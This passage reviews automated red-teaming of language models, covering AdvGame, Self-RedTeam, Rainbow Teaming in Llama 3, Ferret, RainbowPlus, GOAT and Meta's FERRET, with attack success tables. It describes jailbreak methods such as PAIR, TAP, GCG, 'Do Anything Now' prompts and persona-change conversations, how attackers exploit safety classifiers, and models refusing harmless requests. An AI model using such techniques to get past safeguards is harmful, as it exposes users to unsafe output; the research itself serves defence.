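Paulus and colleagues proposed going beyond one cycle of attack and defence. Three of the five researchers returned to the idea in AdvGame, a later FAIR project that trains the attacker and target at the same time (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*).

They compared it with Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues described in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues found that this produced 17.8% more diverse attacks than training an attacker against a fixed target, and that the resulting models were more robust than models fine-tuned on a fixed set of attacks.

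Paulus and colleagues object to using one model as both attacker and target, and to making the game zero-sum. A model that writes harmful attacks when asked is itself unsafe, so AdvGame uses two separate models. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever it gets the target to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. This makes the attacker's task too easy and teaches the target little.

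AdvGame therefore gives the attacker a different goal. The attacker starts with a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing what it asks for. The target should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. The attacker tries to make the target comply with a harmful request or deflect a harmless one, so training penalises needless refusals, whereas the Rainbow Teaming and AdvPrompter experiments trained on refusals alone.

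As in Rainbow Teaming, a judge compares two responses instead of giving each a score. The target then trains to reduce

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x))]).

Here *x* is the attacker's prompt, *a* is the response the judge preferred and *b* is the other response. The target gives response *a* with probability π(a|x), and π₀ is the same probability before training. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β is 0.1. The loss falls as *a* becomes more likely and *b* less likely than before training. The attacker's loss has the same formula, with pairs of prompts in place of pairs of responses.

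The team tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, the first five rows give attack success rates, where lower is better. The last two give the share of harmless requests that the model answered, where higher is better.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ready-made attacks | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| "Do Anything Now" prompts | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
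| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
| Harmless requests that resemble attacks | 100.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |
| Harmless requests with alarming words | 82.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 88.0% |

The results for PAIR, its relative TAP, and GCG are the strongest evidence, because these attacks were run from scratch against each trained model. After AdvGame training, PAIR and TAP succeeded roughly four to six times less often than before. Self-RedTeam gave less protection, with PAIR still succeeding 37.2% of the time on Qwen and 23.7% on Llama. GCG still succeeded about a quarter of the time against AdvGame, which trains only on readable prompts and so doesn't cover GCG's strings of characters.

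Llama improved less evenly than Qwen. It remained vulnerable to "Do Anything Now" prompts, which people had written and shared online, and it stopped answering almost 30% of harmless requests that resemble attacks. Paulus and colleagues think this happened because its attacker was too weak to write enough difficult harmless prompts for Llama to learn from. The trained Llama did well on ordinary tasks. Its MMLU score barely changed, and its score on Arena-Hard, a test in which a model judges answers to difficult user questions, rose from 33.6 to 41.0.

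A model with a low attack success rate may also refuse many harmless requests. The same paper tested LifelongSA, another group's defence, which alternates between training an attacker and a target. Its Llama 3 model cut the success rate of HarmBench's ready-made attacks to 1.3%, but answered only 11% of the harmless requests that resemble attacks. The model behind Rainbow Teaming's 0.3% result might have the same problem, but only a test on harmless prompts could show this.

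Joint training accounts for only part of AdvGame's gains. In an ablation on Qwen, the team trained only the target, and the attack success rate on HarmBench was 5.1%, compared with 4.7% for the full method. The difference was larger on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the dataset that supplied the training requests, where the rate was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% for the full method. The WildJailbreak rate was 69.6% before any training, so most of the improvement didn't depend on a better attacker.

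Other parts of the method mattered more. Scoring responses one at a time instead of in pairs raised the HarmBench rate to 14.1%. The method generates training examples with a running average of recent model versions, which makes training steadier. Using the latest models instead raised the rate to 19.9%. These ablations used ready-made prompts, so they may understate how much an improving attacker helps against new attacks.

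### What Meta used in Llama 3

Rainbow Teaming contributed to the safety fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3, a released model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024). The team mainly used human-generated data from outside vendors, and added synthetic data to improve quality and coverage. It generated adversarial prompts by giving a model examples and carefully written instructions, by altering seed prompts to reflect new attacks, and with "advanced algorithms including Rainbow Teaming". The section on safety fine-tuning does not mention MART or AdvPrompter.

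The Llama Team does not say how many prompts came from Rainbow Teaming, and it reports no comparison with a model trained without them. We therefore can't credit any of Llama 3's safety results to the method alone. Rainbow Teaming's success rate of about 92% against Llama 3-Instruct 8B doesn't show that such training failed either, because Meta released that model in April 2024 and the Llama Team's results are for the Llama 3.1 models, released in July.

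Harmless requests got much more attention in Meta's recipe than in the Rainbow Teaming experiment. The team collected "borderline" prompts, which closely resemble adversarial ones but deserve a helpful answer, and used a higher proportion of them in the harder risk areas. It tracked both how often the model broke safety policy and how often it refused harmless prompts, since a model that always refuses would get a perfect safety score. Human experts also red-teamed the models, with some help from automated conversations similar to PAIR.

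Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share of safety data than those with 70 billion to become comparably safe. The larger models were also better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones. The Rainbow Teaming, AdvPrompter and AdvGame training experiments all used target models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models might gain the same protection with fewer needless refusals.

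## How did other researchers receive Rainbow Teaming, and what came after it?

Rainbow Teaming was presented as a talk at a 2024 ICLR workshop, and NeurIPS accepted it for its main track later that year. Researchers outside Meta kept the grid of risks and attack styles but changed how the search fills it. Meta's later automated red-teaming systems, GOAT and FERRET, dropped the grid and used conversations instead of single prompts.

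### What the authors left open

Samvelyan and colleagues named several limits of Rainbow Teaming. Its categories are fixed, it needs a lot of computing, and it is weak at producing one particular piece of text. It also keeps only one prompt per cell, so the size of the grid caps the size of the archive. To raise that cap, they suggested adding categories or storing several prompts in each cell.

Rainbow Teaming is also hard to replicate, because the team withheld the mutator's instructions and used an in-house model that outsiders can't obtain. Other groups can rebuild the method's structure, but they have to write their own instructions and use a different model. Scores for "Rainbow Teaming" in later papers therefore measure reconstructions, and a low score may reflect a weaker mutator.

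### Ferret: several candidates per step

In *Ferret*, Pala, Toh and colleagues (2025) tried to make the search faster and less dependent on a large mutator. The team, from two universities in Singapore, used Mistral 7B to write and compare prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues had used models ten times that size for both tasks.

Ferret picks a parent prompt and a weak cell much as Rainbow Teaming does, but writes several candidate prompts for that cell instead of one and discards any too similar to the parent. Llama Guard 2 then checks whether each remaining prompt belongs to the intended risk category, a step Rainbow Teaming lacks. A scoring function picks the most harmful candidate, which replaces the stored prompt if it scores higher.

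Pala and colleagues tried four scoring functions: Llama Guard 2's probability that a result is unsafe, pairwise comparisons by Mistral, a combination of the two, and a reward model. To train the reward model, they ran the Rainbow Teaming procedure with five candidate prompts per step, ranked them using Mistral and Llama Guard, and turned the rankings into 24,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse prompt.

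The table gives success rates for a grid of 11 risks and 10 attack styles. Llama Guard 2 counted a response as a success only if it violated the risk category of its cell, while GPT-4 counted any unsafe response.

| Method | Llama 2-chat 7B, Llama Guard 2 | Llama 2-chat 7B, GPT-4 | Llama 3-Instruct 8B, Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3-Instruct 8B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, rebuilt | 49% | 92% | 60% | 90% |
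| The same with a category filter | 89% | 81% | 92% | 80% |
| Ferret, Llama Guard 2 score | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% |
| Ferret, pairwise judge | 97% | 75% | 99% | 89% |
| Ferret, judge and Llama Guard 2 | 94% | 91% | 95% | 80% |
| Ferret, reward model | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% |

Ferret's main claim is a 46% improvement over Rainbow Teaming, which is the difference in percentage points between 49% and 95%, as measured by Llama Guard 2. Measured by GPT-4, Ferret leads by three points on Llama 2 and trails by one on Llama 3. These small differences mean little, because each rate seems to come from a single archive of 110 prompts.

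Pala and colleagues say they could not precisely reproduce the original results, which they attribute mainly to their smaller mutator. Yet GPT-4 judged 92% of their reconstruction's attacks on Llama 2 successful, the same rate as in the original paper. Many of these prompts, however, drew a different kind of harm from the one intended. In the violent crimes category, for example, GPT-4 marked 90% of responses as unsafe, but Llama Guard 2 found none that violated the category. This suggests that a small mutator often misses the intended category when its prompts aren't filtered. Adding the category filter alone raised Llama Guard 2's rate from 49% to 89%, so most of Ferret's advantage by that measure comes from the filter rather than from ranking several candidates.

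Ranking did shorten the search. With the reward model, Ferret reached a 75% success rate in 112 minutes, compared with 202 for the filtered version of Rainbow Teaming. It reached 90% in 299 minutes, compared with 352, the 15.2% saving reported in the abstract. These times exclude training the reward model.

### RainbowPlus: many prompts per cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) took up the suggestion of storing several prompts in each cell. The method generates 20 candidates per step and keeps every one whose response has at least a 60% probability of being unsafe, according to a small version of Llama Guard 3. It adds new prompts to the old ones instead of replacing them, so a run produces thousands of prompts instead of 100.

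The change also explains why they gave up pairwise comparison. Suppose that a new prompt must beat every prompt already in its cell. Adding one to a cell that holds *j* prompts takes *j* comparisons, so growing *N* cells from one prompt to *M* + 1 takes

N × (1 + 2 + … + M) = N × M(M + 1) / 2

comparisons. Scoring each new prompt separately takes only *N* × *M* evaluations. With 100 cells and 100 new prompts for each, that is 505,000 comparisons or 10,000 scores. However, the slower method in this calculation is hypothetical. Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell, so a candidate never has more than one opponent.

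In practice, RainbowPlus was faster on two target models and slower on two. The ranges below cover six sets of starting prompts.

| Target | Success, Rainbow Teaming | Success, RainbowPlus | Hours, Rainbow Teaming | Hours, RainbowPlus | Prompts kept by RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36–47% | 70–76% | 14.8 | 10.8 | 8,100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3–14% | 40–87% | 1.2 | 8.4 | 7,165 |
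| Qwen2.5 7B | 29–32% | 79–87% | 8.8 | 4.8 | 6,370 |
| Ministral 8B | 54–64% | 87–89% | 2.5 | 6.6 | 10,418 |

The abstract reports a 95.55% success rate for Ministral alongside the figure of 10,418 prompts, but that rate is for a reduced archive with only the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. The full archive had a success rate of 87.39% on the same starting prompts.

Dang and colleagues don't say whose code they ran for Rainbow Teaming, but they can't have used the original mutator, because they name Qwen2.5-3B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. If they ran Rainbow Teaming as they describe it, with one candidate per iteration, their 1,000 iterations gave it about ten candidates per cell, while the original experiments had at least 320. RainbowPlus had up to 200. Their appendix also repeats the sign error in Rainbow Teaming's pseudocode, which would misdirect the search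 if their code shares it. Pala and colleagues print the rule with the correct sign. Any of these differences could help explain why a method that reached 90% or more in the original experiments reached only 3 to 14% on Gemma, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original.

### Does scoring bring back the old problem?

Samvelyan and colleagues preferred a judge because their score-based version exploited Llama Guard and then stalled at the maximum score, but Ferret and RainbowPlus both went back to scores.

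When Ferret used Llama Guard 2's score to choose prompts, the attack success rate against Llama 2 was 100% according to Llama Guard 2 but 78% according to GPT-4. Pala and colleagues suggest that this version overfits to Llama Guard 2. The version with a pairwise judge had an equally large gap, 97% to 75%, so comparing pairs doesn't prevent the problem by itself. That judge has 7 billion parameters and may be too weak for the task. Part of the gap may also exist because Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 define unsafe content differently. In most versions, the gap was widest for specialised advice, a category in which Llama Guard 2 counts financial, medical or legal advice as a violation and GPT-4 often classified the responses as safe.

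The reward model does better. GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2 both scored its archive at 95% on Llama 2, and their scores differed by only five points on Llama 3. The reward model may still have inherited flaws from Mistral and Llama Guard, which ranked its training data, but GPT-4's similar scores are reassuring.

RainbowPlus avoids the problem of the maximum score, because a new prompt doesn't have to beat an old one to enter the archive, but it does little to prevent exploitation of the classifier. A 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 selects the prompts and an 8-billion-parameter version measures success, and the comparison with Rainbow Teaming uses no other evaluator. In one test, raising the entry threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. We should expect such an increase if the two related classifiers agree with each other, whether or not the responses are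 harmful.

### Specified requests and newer models

Dang and colleagues also tested RainbowPlus on HarmBench, a fixed set of 400 specific harmful requests, so RainbowPlus couldn't choose easier subjects. It succeeded on 79% of requests against Llama 2-chat 7B and on more than 90% against nine other small open models. The best rival attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 36% against Llama 2. RainbowPlus's results look far better than Rainbow Teaming's 7 behaviours out of 100 on JailbreakBench, but they depend on the scoring, which counted a request as broken if any prompt derived from it drew an unsafe response. Most of the rivals' figures also came from earlier papers.

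RainbowPlus did much worse against OpenAI's models, succeeding on 29% of requests with GPT-4o Mini and 6% with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025. Asking GPT-4.1 Nano directly for the harmful material worked 3.3% of the time, so the search added little. AutoDAN-Turbo reached 20.5% on the same model, which shows that the model had weaknesses RainbowPlus missed. Dang and colleagues suggest that their method needs a warm-up phase to refine its prompts before a test.

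The closest evidence for models released in 2026 comes from tests of other attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several lines of revision at once. TAP succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges ruled it harmful. These rates are shares of attempts, so we can't compare them with the rates for a finished archive. In the same study, a single persuasive prompt with no search succeeded 7.6% of the time against Fable 5.1, so TAP's more elaborate search raised the per-attempt success rate on that model by only about one percentage point.

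### From prompts to conversations

Some of Meta's own researchers objected to the form of these attacks. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, which Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, argues that most people who try to misuse a chatbot borrow tricks shared online rather than spend days perfecting one prompt. If the chatbot refuses, they reply and try something else. Two of these researchers, Maya Pavlova and Aaron Grattafiori, had given feedback on Rainbow Teaming.

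GOAT attacks a target model through conversation. It starts with a harmful goal and a list of seven known techniques, such as fictional scenarios and changes of persona. After each reply from the target, it reasons about what happened, chooses one or more techniques and writes the next message. On JailbreakBench, it succeeded within ten attempts on 96% of behaviours against Llama 3.1 8B, 91% against Llama 3.1 70B and 94% against GPT-4o.

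GOAT handles the specified requests that Rainbow Teaming was weak at, but someone has to supply them, and it doesn't look for new kinds of harm or reward variety. In *RedTWIZ* (2025), a team in a contest run by Amazon tried to combine the advantages of both methods. Its attack fills a ten-by-ten grid, adapted from Rainbow Teaming and Ferret, with sets of prompts for whole conversations. It scores each conversation from 0 to 1, mainly for getting the target to write malicious code.

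### Meta's FERRET

Meta's next system, described in *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026), is unrelated to the Singapore method of almost the same name. It is an attacker from Meta Superintelligence Labs that finds its own opening messages and then develops them into conversations. Three of the paper's four authors had worked on GOAT. Mehrabi and colleagues criticise earlier methods that search for prompts, including MART and the work of Perez and colleagues, for stopping after one message. They don't cite Rainbow Teaming, which also searches for prompts and stops after one message.

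FERRET starts from a written safety policy, an attack technique and a few examples. It writes an opening message, records whether the target's response broke the policy, and uses this record to write later openings. It then continues each conversation for up to three turns. Some messages include images, which may contain part of the request as text. The attacker can also invent techniques that aren't on its list, so the techniques are no longer fixed as they were in Rainbow Teaming's grid. The policies are still fixed, because they are those of Llama Guard.

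Mehrabi and colleagues compared FERRET with GOAT and with FLIRT, an older method that learns from its own successful prompts but sends only one message. All three used the same techniques, including some that use images, and Llama Guard judged the results.

| Target | FLIRT | GOAT | FERRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.8% | 18.1% | 21.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9.8% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

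GOAT's 15.2% success rate on GPT-4o is far below its earlier 94%, mostly because the new figure counts single conversations, while the earlier one counted a success in any of ten attempts. If each of ten independent attempts had a 15.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 81% of the time (1 − 0.848¹⁰). Different goals, shorter conversations and a different classifier may account for the rest of the gap.

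Most of FERRET's lead over FLIRT comes from its extra turns. When each method sent only one message, FERRET scored 13.7% against Maverick and FLIRT scored 12.8%. Human experts labelled 250 of these single-message attacks from each method and found 15 successes for FERRET and 12 for FLIRT, too few to tell which method works better. For full conversations, the experts found a success rate of 27.4%, somewhat higher than the rate from Llama Guard's labels.

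FERRET's success rate also depends on which past attempts it learns from. In the main experiments, it used randomly chosen successes and failures. Using only successes raised its rate against Maverick from 21.7% to 33.0%. The paper doesn't report how varied those attacks were, which matters because Perez and colleagues' attacker became repetitive when they rewarded it for success alone, and FERRET has no archive to prevent repetition. Even in the main experiments, its attacks were slightly less varied than FLIRT's, though more varied than GOAT's.

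### Security theater

A broader criticism applies to red-teaming in general, whether manual or automated. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed industry cases and research papers and found little agreement about what red-teaming is for, what it tests, who should do it and what should happen afterwards. They consider it useful, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little.

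The complaint about undefined scope applies less to Rainbow Teaming than to much other red-teaming. Its grid lists the risks and attack styles a run covers and shows which cells are empty. But even a full grid covers only what its designers listed, so it can make coverage look more complete than it is. The safety grid has no cells for images, long conversations or languages other than English, and many of GOAT's and FERRET's successful attacks used images or long conversations.

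The complaint about undefined consequences applies fully to Rainbow Teaming. Samvelyan and colleagues propose using the archive to diagnose and retrain models, but they don't set an attack success rate at which a developer should delay a release. Their headline rate would be a poor basis for such a rule because it was at least 90% for every model in the main experiments, so it barely distinguishes safer models from weaker ones. Outsiders also can't check what a developer did with the results, since even Meta's paper on Llama 3 doesn't report what the Rainbow Teaming prompts contributed.
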